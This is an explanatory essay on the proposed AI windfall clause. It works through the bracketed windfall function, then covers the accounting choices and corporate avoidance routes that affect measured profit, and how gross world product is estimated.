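# Defining windfall profits from advanced AI relative to gross world product

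## What a windfall function is and how it calculates a payment

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company working on artificial intelligence (AI) to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The company, called a signatory, makes the promise while such profits are still unlikely. The promise contains a formula, called the windfall function, that calculates how much the signatory owes for a year by comparing its profit with the output of the whole world economy in that year.

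The fullest account of the idea comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set it out in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded into a long report of the same name.

One of the two worries behind the proposal is about work. If AI systems could do almost every task more cheaply than people, many people might be unable to find paid work, however willing or well trained they were. Retraining would help less if the technology moved on before workers finished their courses. Poorer countries could also lose a familiar route to development, since cheap labor would no longer attract industry.

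The other worry is that the gains will go to a small group. Automation can shift income from workers to shareholders, and a small part of the population owns most of the shares. AI may also favor a handful of very large firms. Big companies already have an advantage in data, computing power and scarce researchers, and a system that can apply skills from one field to another makes it more profitable to operate in many fields at once. Taxes would collect some of the gains but mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, while a contract could send money to other countries.

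O'Keefe and colleagues do not forecast either outcome. They note that economists disagree about both, and that AI whose skills transfer badly between fields might produce many separate monopolies rather than a global one. Their argument holds as long as there is a real chance of the bad outcome, because a signatory whose profits stay ordinary owes little or nothing. For the same reason, the clause would not require any large payment if AI destroyed many jobs but the profits were spread over hundreds of firms, none of them near the threshold.

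Promising away part of its enormous profits early, while they are still unlikely, costs a firm little on average, and the promise becomes more expensive as the firm's prospects improve. Agreement is also easier while firms don't know which of them will benefit more. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the book in which the idea first appeared, argues more generally that it is good to start cooperating before anyone knows who will benefit more, but hard to do so because few people yet see the project as important.

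No major AI company had committed to a windfall clause by January 1, 2025, the deadline for the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020). In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a loosely related plan to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund would receive a further 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to disclose. That trigger depends on the value of one company, not on world output.

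### From a fixed ceiling to a share of world output

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom offered it as one way for a firm to honor the broader principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The firm would distribute profits in the ordinary way up to "some very high ceiling (say, a trillion dollars annually)". Profits above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. The trillion dollars was only an example, and Bostrom left the details for later.

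Under Bostrom's formula, a firm owes nothing on profits up to $1 trillion and owes all profits above that. The later version sets the threshold as a share of world output instead of a fixed dollar amount, and it claims only part of the excess.

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the paper and the report, took up the idea as an intern in the summer of 2018. Researchers at the Oxford institute had liked it for some time but had not pursued it because they were unsure whether company directors could lawfully make such a promise. O'Keefe's legal research persuaded them that directors could. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe explained the new measure, which is profit relative to the size of the global economy. A trillion dollars is an astonishing profit today but might be unremarkable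 in an economy many times larger. Since AI could itself bring unusually fast growth, a clause with a fixed dollar threshold might start to bind firms that nobody had intended it to cover.

In a talk in the summer of 2019, O'Keefe listed the choice between a relative and an absolute measure among the open questions. He described a windfall both ways, as trillions of dollars of annual profit or as profit above 1% of world output. Bostrom had already used a relative measure for countries, under which everyone would share the excess if one state's output ever passed, say, 90% of the world's.

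The definition of a windfall also changed between the 2019 paper and the 2020 report. O'Keefe and colleagues first defined it by its cause, as profit that a firm could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The 2020 report defines it by size, with 1% of world output as an indicative threshold. Size can be checked with a formula, while lawyers could argue for years about what caused a profit. However, the newer definition is less specific to AI, since a signatory whose profits reached 1% of world output by some other route would owe the same amount as one that got there through AI.

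### The terms in the formula

In the 2020 report, *profit* means income before income taxes. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and *gross world product* (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDPs. A firm's *proportional profit* is its profit divided by GWP for the same year, written as a percentage. If GWP were $100 trillion, a firm with a profit of $500 billion would have a proportional profit of 0.5%.

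The other two terms come from income tax. Suppose a country taxes only income above $10,000, at 20%. A person who earns $15,000 pays 20% of $5,000, or $1,000. The *marginal rate*, the share due on the last dollar earned, is 20%. The *average rate*, the total payment divided by total income, is about 6.7%. A *bracket* is a range of income taxed at one marginal rate.

### The illustrative function

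The 2019 paper and the 2020 report use the same example, which has four brackets. In the table, *p* is proportional profit in percent. The last column, calculated from the rates, gives the total the firm owes as a percentage of GWP.

| Proportional profit (*p*) | Marginal rate | Total owed, as % of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.009 + 0.20 × (*p* − 1) |
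| 10% to 100% | 50% | 1.809 + 0.50 × (*p* − 10) |

O'Keefe and colleagues associate windfall profits with the third bracket, which begins at 1% of gross world product, so that is the windfall threshold. They found no firm in history whose profits would have reached that bracket.

The same calculation works for any set of brackets. Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ, and let rᵢ be the marginal rate between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ. Then the amount owed, as a share of GWP, is

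W(p) = the sum, for i = 1 to n, of rᵢ × max(0, min(p, tᵢ) − tᵢ₋₁)

The expression min(p, tᵢ) − tᵢ₋₁ measures how much of the profit falls inside bracket i, and taking the maximum with zero sets that amount to zero for brackets the profit does not reach. Multiplying W(p) by GWP gives the payment in dollars, and dividing W(p) by p gives the average rate.

The 2020 report works through the case of a firm whose profit equals 2% of GWP:

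- on the first 0.1% of GWP the firm owes nothing;
- on the next 0.9% it owes 1%, which is 0.009% of GWP;
- on the last 1% it owes 20%, which is 0.2% of GWP.

The total payment is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the firm's profit of 2% of GWP. This average rate is about half the marginal rate of 20%.

The gap between the marginal and average rates is wide near the threshold and narrows slowly. By the same formula, the average rate is 0.9% for a firm at 1% of GWP, about 16% at 5%, and about 18% at 10%. In the top bracket, the average rises toward 50% without reaching it. Reading "20% above the threshold" as "a fifth of the firm's profit" therefore overestimates the payment, and the overestimate is very large for a firm that has only just crossed the threshold.

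In a second example, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a signatory that earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). They chose the profit figure for ease of illustration, not as a prediction. The firm would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion. If the world economy were $100 trillion, the same profit would be 5% of GWP and the firm would owe $809 billion. Under Bostrom's ceiling, taken as $1 trillion in 2010 dollars, it would owe $4 trillion in either case.

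### What the authors wanted from the formula

O'Keefe and colleagues judge the example against six properties: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness. The 2019 paper lists the same six, but uses "elasticity" for scale-sensitivity and "nominal near-windfall commitment" for pre-windfall commitment.

The main argument for brackets is transparency, meaning that outsiders can easily tell what a signatory owes and whether it has paid. O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the team considered several shapes and chose one resembling an income tax because people other than the signatories should be able to understand the contract. A continuously rising rate would avoid sudden steps, but fewer readers could check the result by hand.

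Scale-sensitivity means that the amount owed depends on the size of the world economy, and dividing profit by GWP achieves this. If profit and world output both double, proportional profit stays the same and the payment doubles. Pre-windfall commitment means that a signatory owes a small amount before it reaches the windfall threshold. The 1% rate in the second bracket creates this early obligation, which gives everyone practice while the stakes are low and provides evidence, for legal purposes, that the firm meant its promise.

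Incentive alignment means that a signatory should always gain by earning more. The example meets this test because every marginal rate is below 100%. Even in the top bracket, the firm keeps half of each extra dollar before tax. Bostrom's version fails because a firm keeps none of its profit above the ceiling, so it has no financial reason to earn it. Brackets would also fail if crossing 1% of GWP made the 20% rate apply to the whole profit. A firm just below the line would keep about 0.99% of GWP, while a firm just above it would keep only 0.8% and would need profits of roughly 1.24% of GWP to keep as much. Firms near the line would have a strong reason to hold profits down, for instance by spending on equipment they did not need.

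The paper also argues that, because the total owed rises without a jump, the incentive to keep profits artificially low never jumps either. Its example doesn't seem to support this. The incentive to hide one more dollar of profit depends on the marginal rate, which jumps from 1% to 20% when profits reach 1% of GWP. A signatory above that threshold still gains from earning another dollar, but it gains more if it can report that dollar somewhere the clause does not reach.

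Adequacy and competitiveness are in tension. Adequacy means that payments should be in proportion to the problems that motivate the clause. There is little evidence that they would be, because O'Keefe and colleagues call the $488 billion in the 2060 example substantial but do not compare it with an estimate of what mass unemployment would cost. Competitiveness means that signing should not leave a firm unable to keep up with rivals that did not sign. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that any firm earning more than 1% of world output is already extraordinarily successful and could still invest on a huge scale. This argument is weaker for a firm still competing to develop advanced AI, since its investors may prefer a rival that has made no such promise. O'Keefe had raised this danger in the 2019 talk, saying that if only the more public-spirited firms signed, the clause could make a less scrupulous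 firm more likely to develop advanced AI first.

The numbers in the table are not recommendations. The 2019 paper describes the function as a preliminary proposal. The 2020 report is more cautious, calling it a proof of concept and a baseline for others to build on, and warning readers not to take it as a firm proposal. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe said he would be very surprised if it turned out to be the right function, because there are so many possible functions and so few have been examined.

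## Measuring the firm's profit

The windfall function uses only one number from the signatory, its profit for the year. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income taxes, as reported in the firm's financial statements. They call this definition sufficient for an introductory report and expect further discussion of accounting methods. The accounts of the large AI firms have since become much harder to interpret, and for some firms the choice of definition now changes a single quarter's profit by tens of billions of dollars.

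### Before or after tax

O'Keefe and colleagues appear not to have followed their own definition when they placed real firms in the brackets. They used 2018 profits of about $111 billion for the oil company Saudi Aramco and $59.5 billion for Apple. Both figures are net income, or profit after income tax. Saudi Aramco's income before income taxes is almost twice as large, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Year Ended December 31, 2018*. The gap is smaller in Apple's *Q4 FY18 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2018). The percentages below use the 2020 report's 2018 GWP figure of $85.791 trillion.

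| Firm | Net income, 2018 | Share of GWP | Income before income taxes, 2018 | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $111.1 billion | 0.129% | $212.8 billion | 0.248% |
| Apple | $59.5 billion | 0.069% | $72.9 billion | 0.085% |

Neither firm changes bracket, so the point that O'Keefe and colleagues were making survives. The payment does change. At 1% of everything above 0.1% of GWP, Aramco would have owed about $253 million on its net income and $1.27 billion on its pre-tax income, five times as much. Apple would have owed nothing either way. (Apple's figures cover a year that ended on September 29, so a clause also needs a rule for matching a firm's financial year with a calendar year of world output.)

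Measured profit also depends on what counts as a tax. Aramco subtracts $55.6 billion of production royalties, excise and other taxes to calculate its income before income taxes. The definition therefore treats royalties as a cost and income tax as part of profit, although the Saudi state imposes both. Adding back the $55.6 billion would bring Aramco's profit to 0.313% of GWP. The same issue would arise for an AI firm if governments taxed its revenue or computing power instead of its income.

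A pre-tax measure treats equally profitable firms alike wherever they pay tax. Income tax took 48% of Aramco's pre-tax income and 18% of Apple's, so an after-tax measure would count 52 cents of each pre-tax dollar Aramco earned and 82 cents of each one Apple earned. An after-tax measure would also let a firm's home country reduce the payment to everyone else by raising its tax rate, which is a problem for a promise meant to send money across borders.

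The argument for measuring profit after tax is that a firm cannot give away money that a government has already collected. When the 2020 report appeared, the US federal tax rate on companies was 21%, and a company could deduct donations only up to 10% of its taxable income. Under the illustrative function, the payment passes 10% of profit once profit reaches about 1.9% of GWP. If the payment counted as a donation and taxable income equaled reported profit, a firm above that level would keep about 61 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket and 31 cents in the 50% bracket, compared with 80 and 50 cents under the clause's rates alone. O'Keefe and colleagues leave taxation out of the function because it is complex. They tentatively recommend that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the payment, with an independent body to judge whether a tax qualifies.

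The definition uses "income before income taxes", which is what remains after expenses. Firms normally record donations as an expense, so the windfall payment would reduce the profit used to calculate it. For a firm whose profit before the payment is 2% of GWP, the amount owed would fall from 0.209% of GWP to about 0.174%. The clause should define profit as income before both the windfall payment and income tax.

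### Which companies, and which of their profits

The illustrative function uses consolidated profit, which is calculated by treating a parent company and the companies it controls as one business and cancelling out sales between them. O'Keefe and colleagues would ideally require consolidated accounts once the obligations become serious, partly because they make the amount easier to check. Public companies already publish these accounts, but a private AI developer may not. Its clause would therefore need to require audited accounts and give someone outside the firm the right to see them.

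Consolidation depends on control, and many of the important links between AI firms are stakes too small to give control. Such a stake can affect the investor's profit through changes in the other company's valuation or through its results. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* describes an example of each in results for the third quarter of 2025. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion because investors had put a higher value on Anthropic. Microsoft, which held 27% of OpenAI, recorded its share of OpenAI's losses, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion.

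The clause could also count either all of a signatory's profit or only the part that comes from AI. The 2020 report counts all of it. Counting only AI profit would fit the purpose of the clause better and would avoid charging a firm for success in an unrelated business. But AI profit would be hard to separate from other profit, as the example of Alphabet, Google's parent, shows. According to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI investment with increasing the number of Google searches. Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody outside the company could say how much of that revenue would have existed without AI, and the company could save billions of dollars by understating AI's share. It would also have to divide the cost of data centers that serve both AI products and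 older products.

Counting all of a firm's profit, not only its profit from AI, is cruder but can be checked. Its main drawback is that a firm that is already large would owe more on the same AI profit than a start-up with no other business. A signatory with big profits from advertising or retail would use up the lower brackets on those profits, and might owe 20% on its first dollar of profit from advanced AI.

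### Investment, depreciation and pay in shares

Accounting profit and free cash flow, the usual cash measure, can differ widely in a year of heavy investment. When a firm buys a server, it subtracts the whole price from that year's free cash flow, but it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the server and subtracts only each year's share, called depreciation, from accounting profit.

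In 2018 the distinction mattered little for the two firms in the table. Apple spent $13.3 billion on property and equipment and recorded $10.9 billion in depreciation, so deducting the purchases instead of the depreciation would have lowered its pre-tax profit by about 3%. Aramco's profit would have fallen by about 11%.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet made a profit under an accounting measure but not under a cash measure. Finance.ua's *Акції Alphabet обвалилися після звіту* (2026) reported that it made an operating profit of $40.6 billion and generated $42.3 billion of cash from operations, but spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, so its free cash flow was about minus $9.1 billion. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) notes that this was the second negative quarter in a row and that analysts expected more until late 2027. A firm in this position would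 owe nothing under a cash measure but could owe a good deal under an accounting measure, and it would then have to borrow, sell shares or invest less to pay. Alphabet had no trouble raising funds that quarter, when it issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion from new shares.

Current profit also excludes much of the cost of the capacity now being built, because its full depreciation will appear in the accounts only in later years. Marek Pokorný, an analyst quoted in iDNES.cz's *Alphabet ve druhém čtvrtletí téměř zečtyřnásobil zisk, tržby překonaly odhady*, pointed out that Alphabet's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 exceeded its operating profit for the first time.

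How quickly the cost of equipment reduces a firm's reported profit depends on its managers' estimate of how long the equipment will last. Alphabet expected capital expenditure of between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026. If a firm spent $200 billion on equipment and spread the cost evenly over four years, its profit would fall by $50 billion a year. Over six years, the reduction would be about $33 billion a year. The total is the same, but the timing matters under a bracketed formula because the firm's obligation depends on each year's profit. A signatory about to cross the windfall threshold could lower its reported profit by shortening its estimate of how long its chips will last, and for AI chips a shorter estimate would be plausible. A clause could make this harder by fixing depreciation periods for each type of equipment, though these would become less realistic as the technology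 changes.

Pay in shares is an expense that uses no cash. Apple gave employees shares worth $5.3 billion in its 2018 financial year and deducted that amount from profit. Without the deduction, its pre-tax profit would have been about 7% higher. The deduction is reasonable, since existing shareholders give up part of the company. Paying ordinary staff in shares is a poor way to avoid the clause, because shareholders would give away a dollar to save 20 or 50 cents. It becomes attractive when the recipients control the firm. A founder could reduce the payment due under the clause by taking part of a windfall as salary in shares instead of as a return on shares already owned.

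The date of the grant also matters. In a legal argument, O'Keefe and colleagues mention the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were technically worth nothing when issued but later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Options granted early, when a firm is still small, hardly reduce its later profit and so do little harm to the clause. Large grants in a windfall year would do more harm, but a cap on the insider pay that a signatory may deduct would prevent this problem.

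### Gains on stakes in other AI firms

Alphabet reported net income of $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, perhaps the largest quarterly profit of any company in history. Roytburg (2026) explained in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* that $99 billion of Alphabet's pre-tax income came from gains on shares in other companies, mostly Anthropic and SpaceX. Without those gains, which added $77.1 billion after tax, net income would have been $35 billion.

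In the next quarter, Alphabet instead recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, which TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) attributes to a fall in the price of SpaceX shares, and net income dropped to $26.2 billion. Operating profit from the ordinary business hardly changed, at about $41 billion in both quarters. It was 30% higher than a year earlier, while net income was 25% lower.

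Unrealized gains on shares fit badly into a formula that divides profit by gross world product (GWP), because they raise profit without adding to the world's output of goods and services. Suppose that GWP is $100 trillion and a signatory owns a tenth of an AI company whose market value rises by $15 trillion in a year. The signatory would report a profit of $1.5 trillion, or 1.5% of GWP, and would owe $109 billion without having sold anything. If the price fell back the next year, the signatory would report an equally large loss, but the illustrative function provides no refund.

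A signatory can also influence these gains. Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends some of the money on Google's computing services, Anthropic's valuation rises, and Google reports the rise as profit. The tax and accounting consultant Robert Willens made this point to Fortune in April 2026, after a smaller increase in Anthropic's value had supplied nearly half of Alphabet's first-quarter profit. The loop increases reported profit, so a firm would not use it to escape the clause, but a signatory could owe money because of a price it had helped to set.

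Accounting rules also differ on this point. Aramco reports under international standards, which allow changes in the value of some shareholdings to be recorded outside net income, in a separate statement. In 2018 it recorded a fall of $216 million this way. If a signatory used the same treatment for a stake in an AI developer, the stake could rise by a trillion dollars without affecting the signatory's "income before income taxes", and the signatory would owe much less than a firm with an identical investment that counted the gain as income.

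The simplest fix is to leave out changes in the value of shares and count a gain only when the firm sells them. The firm then has cash to pay with, and no year's payment depends on a price that may not last. But a firm that held its AI investments through minority stakes and never sold would avoid payment completely. To cover that case, the clause could count the signatory's share of the other company's actual profit each year, as Microsoft recorded its share of OpenAI's losses, and skip companies that have signed a clause of their own. Otherwise Anthropic's profits could lead to one payment by Anthropic and another by its shareholders. The fix would make the formula less transparent, because people could no longer copy the profit figure from a published account.

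### Firms that reinvest everything, and firms with past losses

O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to be able to reinvest prudently without being penalized. If the allowance for reinvestment were broad enough, however, a very large firm could owe nothing indefinitely.

Money spent on research, salaries or rented computing reduces profit in the same year. Apple spent $14.2 billion on research and development in its 2018 financial year and deducted all of it. An AI firm that spent its entire surplus this way would report no profit, however large its revenue became.

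Buying equipment can also eliminate reported profit, but it takes longer. Suppose that GWP stays at $100 trillion and a firm earns $1 trillion a year before depreciation. It spends all of that on computers and writes each purchase off over five years, starting the year after it buys them. In the first year it reports a profit of $1 trillion. In the second, depreciation is $200 billion and profit is $800 billion. By the sixth year, depreciation has reached $1 trillion, and profit is zero for as long as the spending continues. The firm would owe $25 billion in total over the first five years and nothing afterward, while buying computers worth 1% of GWP every year.

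Growth weakens this effect because depreciation lags behind spending. If the firm's surplus and its spending both grew by 20% a year, about 40% of the surplus would still show up as profit. A cash measure has no such lag, so a firm that reinvests everything owes nothing in any year, whether or not it is growing.

This result can be defended, since shareholders have not yet received the money and the clause will apply if the investments pay off and the firm stops expanding. But the clause also responds to worries about concentrated wealth and power, and a firm that buys a large part of the world's computers each year has plenty of both. Its shareholders can become rich from a rising share price without receiving a dividend. A formula based on market value would cover this firm. A formula based on profit could cover some of the money paid to shareholders by treating dividends and share buybacks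 as profit whenever they exceed the profit reported since signing.

Because the illustrative function considers each year separately, a firm can owe money even if past losses cancel out its profit. A firm might lose 0.5% of GWP a year for four years while developing advanced AI, then earn 2% of GWP in the fifth. It would have made nothing over the five years but would owe 0.209% of GWP. Even without losses, a firm owes more if its profits are uneven. A firm that earns nothing in one year and 2% of GWP in the next owes 0.209%, while a firm that earns 1% in both years owes 0.018% in total.

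Tax systems commonly let companies deduct old losses from new profits, and a windfall clause could do the same. Investors would welcome this because they would recover their money before the large rates applied. But a firm could build up enormous losses on paper and carry them into the windfall years. Capping the deduction at, say, half of each year's profit would help keep some payments coming. Applying the formula to average profit over three or five years would smooth out rises and falls, including those caused by share prices, but the money would arrive after the disruption it was meant to relieve.

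### Moving the profit or the assets

Besides choosing how to report its profit, the firm might try to move it to where the clause does not apply. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in the 2019 paper that signatories might use contractual loopholes or "strategic accounting practices", and the 2020 report addresses three specific routes.

The first way a firm could escape its promise is to assign the profit to an affiliate, meaning a parent, subsidiary or sister company that did not sign. Haydn Belfield raised this objection in an unpublished paper. The tactic resembles the way some American companies move their legal home abroad to lower their taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide, so moving profit between them would not change the total. US companies had been able to postpone tax by keeping earnings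 offshore, but the clause need not allow this. A firm that moved profits for this purpose might also break laws against transfers meant to keep assets from creditors, or breach the duty to perform contracts in good faith.

These replies work well when the parent signs. They are weaker if only a subsidiary signs, because a subsidiary has no power over its parent, and the report acknowledges in a note that a subsidiary's guarantees for its parent are harder to enforce. They also cover only companies under common control. A signatory could license its best model cheaply to a company of which it owns 49% and its own shareholders own the rest. It would then count at most 49% of that company's profit. The clause would need to cover companies under common ownership as well as common control, and to recalculate profit when signatories deal with related companies at prices an unrelated company would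 not get.

The second way to avoid the windfall payment is to distribute the profit to shareholders before the payment falls due. Dividends do not lower the amount owed, since they come out of profit the firm has already counted, but they can leave the firm without the money to pay it. The counterargument is that companies may generally pay dividends only out of surplus, meaning assets left over after liabilities, and that a legally binding windfall obligation is a liability. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a narrow exception that sometimes lets a company without a surplus pay a dividend from the profits of the current or previous year. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause should forbid such dividends until the firm has met its obligation.

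Timing is a weakness because firms often pay dividends every quarter, but nobody can calculate the windfall payment until the year is over and an estimate of GWP exists. The clause could require signatories to set money aside each quarter based on expected profit, and it should mention share buybacks by name. In its 2018 financial year, Apple returned $13.7 billion to shareholders as dividends and $72.7 billion through buybacks, so a rule about dividends alone would have covered less than a sixth of the money.

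### Selling the AI to a firm that has not signed

The third route is to sell the valuable AI assets to a company that has made no promise. O'Keefe and colleagues reply with the example of XYZ Corp., which owns AI assets with a present value of $X trillion. The clause will take two-thirds of that value, leaving shareholders one-third. If XYZ sells, the price counts as profit, so the clause takes two-thirds of the price too. Shareholders therefore lose by any sale below $X trillion, and directors who accepted less would fail in their duty to them.

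The reply assumes that the average rate on the sale is the same as the average rate on the profits the firm gives up. Under a function with brackets it generally won't be. (Nor could the rate be two-thirds under the illustrative function, where the average never reaches 50%.)

Suppose an AI system is certain to earn 2% of GWP a year for ten years. For simplicity, assume that GWP stays constant, that the firm has no other profits, and that the system has no value in the firm's accounts, and ignore tax and interest. If the firm keeps the system, it owes 0.209% of GWP each year, or 2.09% in total on profits of 20% of GWP, an average rate of about 10%. If it sells the system for 20% of GWP, it owes 6.81% of GWP, an average rate of 34%, because the whole gain falls in one year and most of it is in higher brackets. Shareholders would need a price of about 29% of GWP to do as well as they would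 by keeping the system. The reply is therefore stronger than O'Keefe and colleagues claimed for a lump-sum sale of a proven system.

The reply fails for an early sale. Suppose that GWP is $100 trillion and the system does not work yet, but has a 5% chance of earning the same profits and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected profits are $1 trillion, and the expected cost of the clause is 5% of $2.09 trillion, or about $105 billion. If the firm sells now for $1 trillion, its profit is 1% of GWP and it owes only $9 billion. Any price between about $904 billion and $1 trillion would leave both the seller's shareholders and a buyer not bound by the clause better off. The reply relies on the directors' duty to shareholders to prevent a sale, but here that duty would be a reason to consider one.

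Payment by installments also helps the seller if accounting rules allow it to report the gain year by year, because this keeps each year's profit in a lower bracket. Only the part of the price above the assets' book value counts as profit.

A better defense is for the clause to forbid a signatory to sell or exclusively license its main AI systems unless the buyer signs too. Lenders often restrict a borrower's asset sales in a similar way, and the 2020 report mentions such protections for creditors as a possible model. The restriction would add to the cost of signing by lowering the price that a signatory could get from a buyer that hasn't signed. It also requires somebody to define "main AI systems" in a field where a few departing researchers may take much of the value with them.

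### Splitting the firm in two

O'Keefe and colleagues do not discuss spin-offs, in which a company turns part of its business into a separate company and gives the new company's shares to its own shareholders. There is normally no gain to count, because nobody buys anything and, on the day of the split, the same people own the same assets through two companies instead of one.

If a firm with a profit of 2% of GWP splits into two independent firms with profits of 1% each, the total owed drops from 0.209% of GWP to 0.018%. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the yearly payment falls from $209 billion to $18 billion. This happens even if both new firms are bound by the clause, so requiring successors to honor it does not prevent the drop.

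| Number of equal firms | Profit of each, % of GWP | Total owed, % of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.209 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 |

Because the marginal rate rises and each new firm starts again at the bottom of the scale, a split never increases the total and usually reduces it. In this example nearly all the saving comes from the first split, which takes both halves out of the 20% bracket. Firms far above the threshold gain less from splitting in two. A firm at 10% of GWP that split into two firms at 5% would cut the total from 1.809% to 1.618%. It would have to split into ten firms at 1% to cut the total to 0.09%.

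If the firm split, the two new companies would lose shared data, shared research and some bargaining power, advantages that might have made the original firm so profitable. For the firm at 2% of GWP, a split would save about 10% of profit before tax, so shareholders would gain if it cost them less than that. The cost would be lowest for a firm whose businesses had little to do with each other.

A split might also be desirable. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause would be less necessary if competition authorities broke up a dominant AI firm, because economic power would be less concentrated. Over time the two companies might acquire different owners and really compete. A clause that permanently charged them as one firm would penalize a change that its supporters should want.

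Existing law offers limited protection. A court can undo a transfer a company made to keep assets from its creditors, but directors can nearly always give a business reason for a spin-off. A court can also undo a transfer for which the company received too little in return, if the transfer left it with too few assets or unable to pay its debts. A company that still earns 1% of world output is unlikely to be in that position.

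The contract would therefore need its own rule for spin-offs. It could require the resulting companies to add their profits together, apply the function once to the total, and divide the payment in proportion to each company's profit. In the example, each half would still owe about 0.105% of GWP. The rule could last for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, or for as long as the same shareholders held more than half of both companies, with an exception for break-ups ordered by a competition authority. A test of common ownership could make unrelated firms look like parts of one, because large investment funds hold shares in almost every listed company. Limiting the rule to companies that were once a single signatory would avoid that problem. The rule would also have to cover spin-offs made before the windfall, since a firm that expected very large profits would have a strong incentive to split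 early.

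## Measuring gross world product

Every threshold in the illustrative function is a percentage of gross world product (GWP), so the estimate of GWP determines how many dollars a firm can earn before each rate applies. O'Keefe and colleagues would take the estimate from a designated body such as the World Bank. They accept that people could dispute the true figure, but think a clause can remove enough ambiguity to make costly disputes unlikely. They seem to be right about ordinary statistical errors. A bigger danger is a clause that names the World Bank without specifying which measure to use, because the Bank publishes one world total at market exchange rates and a much larger one at purchasing power parity (PPP).

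### How the World Bank and the IMF build a world total

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate gross world product by converting countries' GDP estimates into dollars and adding them up. Each country's statistical office, or sometimes its central bank or a ministry, estimates GDP in the national currency. The World Bank and the IMF rely largely on the same national figures, but each fills gaps and chooses exchange rates for itself, so their totals differ slightly.

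The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows how much judgment it takes to measure gross world product. The database covers 197 economies. By April 2026 the United States, China, Japan and Germany had supplied actual figures for 2025, but the latest actual figure was from 2024 for Mexico, 2019 for Sudan and 2018 for Venezuela. IMF staff estimate some of the missing years and leave others blank. They have no data for Syria after 2010. For Iran, they replaced the official exchange rate for years from 2018 onward with one they thought was closer to the rates people actually paid.

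These gaps hardly affect the total, because a few countries produce most of the world's output. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts the IMF's October forecasts, gives 2026 output as $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. Together they account for more than 42% of a world total of just over $128 trillion.

The IMF publishes its figures in the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) each spring and fall, most recently in October. The April edition contains the first estimate for the previous year. The World Bank's annual figures follow around midyear. A signatory could therefore have its accounts ready in February but have to wait until at least April to calculate what it owed.

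The figures keep changing after that. The table compares world totals at market exchange rates in the IMF's October 2025 *Statistical Appendix* with those in its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*.

| Year | October 2025 edition | April 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $87.04 trillion | $87.17 trillion | +$0.13 trillion |
| 2024 | $111.11 trillion | $111.60 trillion | +$0.49 trillion |
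| 2025 | $117.17 trillion | $118.18 trillion | +$1.01 trillion |
| 2026 | $123.59 trillion | $126.30 trillion | +$2.71 trillion |

The revision for 2024, a year that had already ended, was less than half a percent. Forecasts changed much more, with the 2026 total rising by over $4 trillion in a year, including a further increase in October. A signatory that set money aside each quarter would be using these less reliable forecasts. Even the 2018 total was still changing more than seven years later, so the amount owed would never be final unless the clause named an edition.

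Some revisions come from counting more of the economy. When Nigeria updated its accounts to cover more digital businesses, informal farming and other activity it had missed, its measured GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%. This raised measured GWP by about $0.2 trillion with no change in actual production. The increase was small because Nigeria's economy is small, but a much smaller percentage revision in the United States or China would add as much.

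### Market exchange rates or purchasing power parity

A haircut costs far less in India than in the United States, so at market exchange rates an Indian haircut adds far less to world output. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for the difference in prices, so that similar haircuts count for similar amounts. Because many services are cheaper in poorer countries, the adjustment makes the world total much larger.

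The table gives the dollar value of the three thresholds under each measure, using the April 2026 totals from the IMF.

| Year and measure | GWP | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, market rates | $118.2 trillion | $118 billion | $1.18 trillion | $11.8 trillion |
| 2025, PPP | $210.3 trillion | $210 billion | $2.10 trillion | $21.0 trillion |
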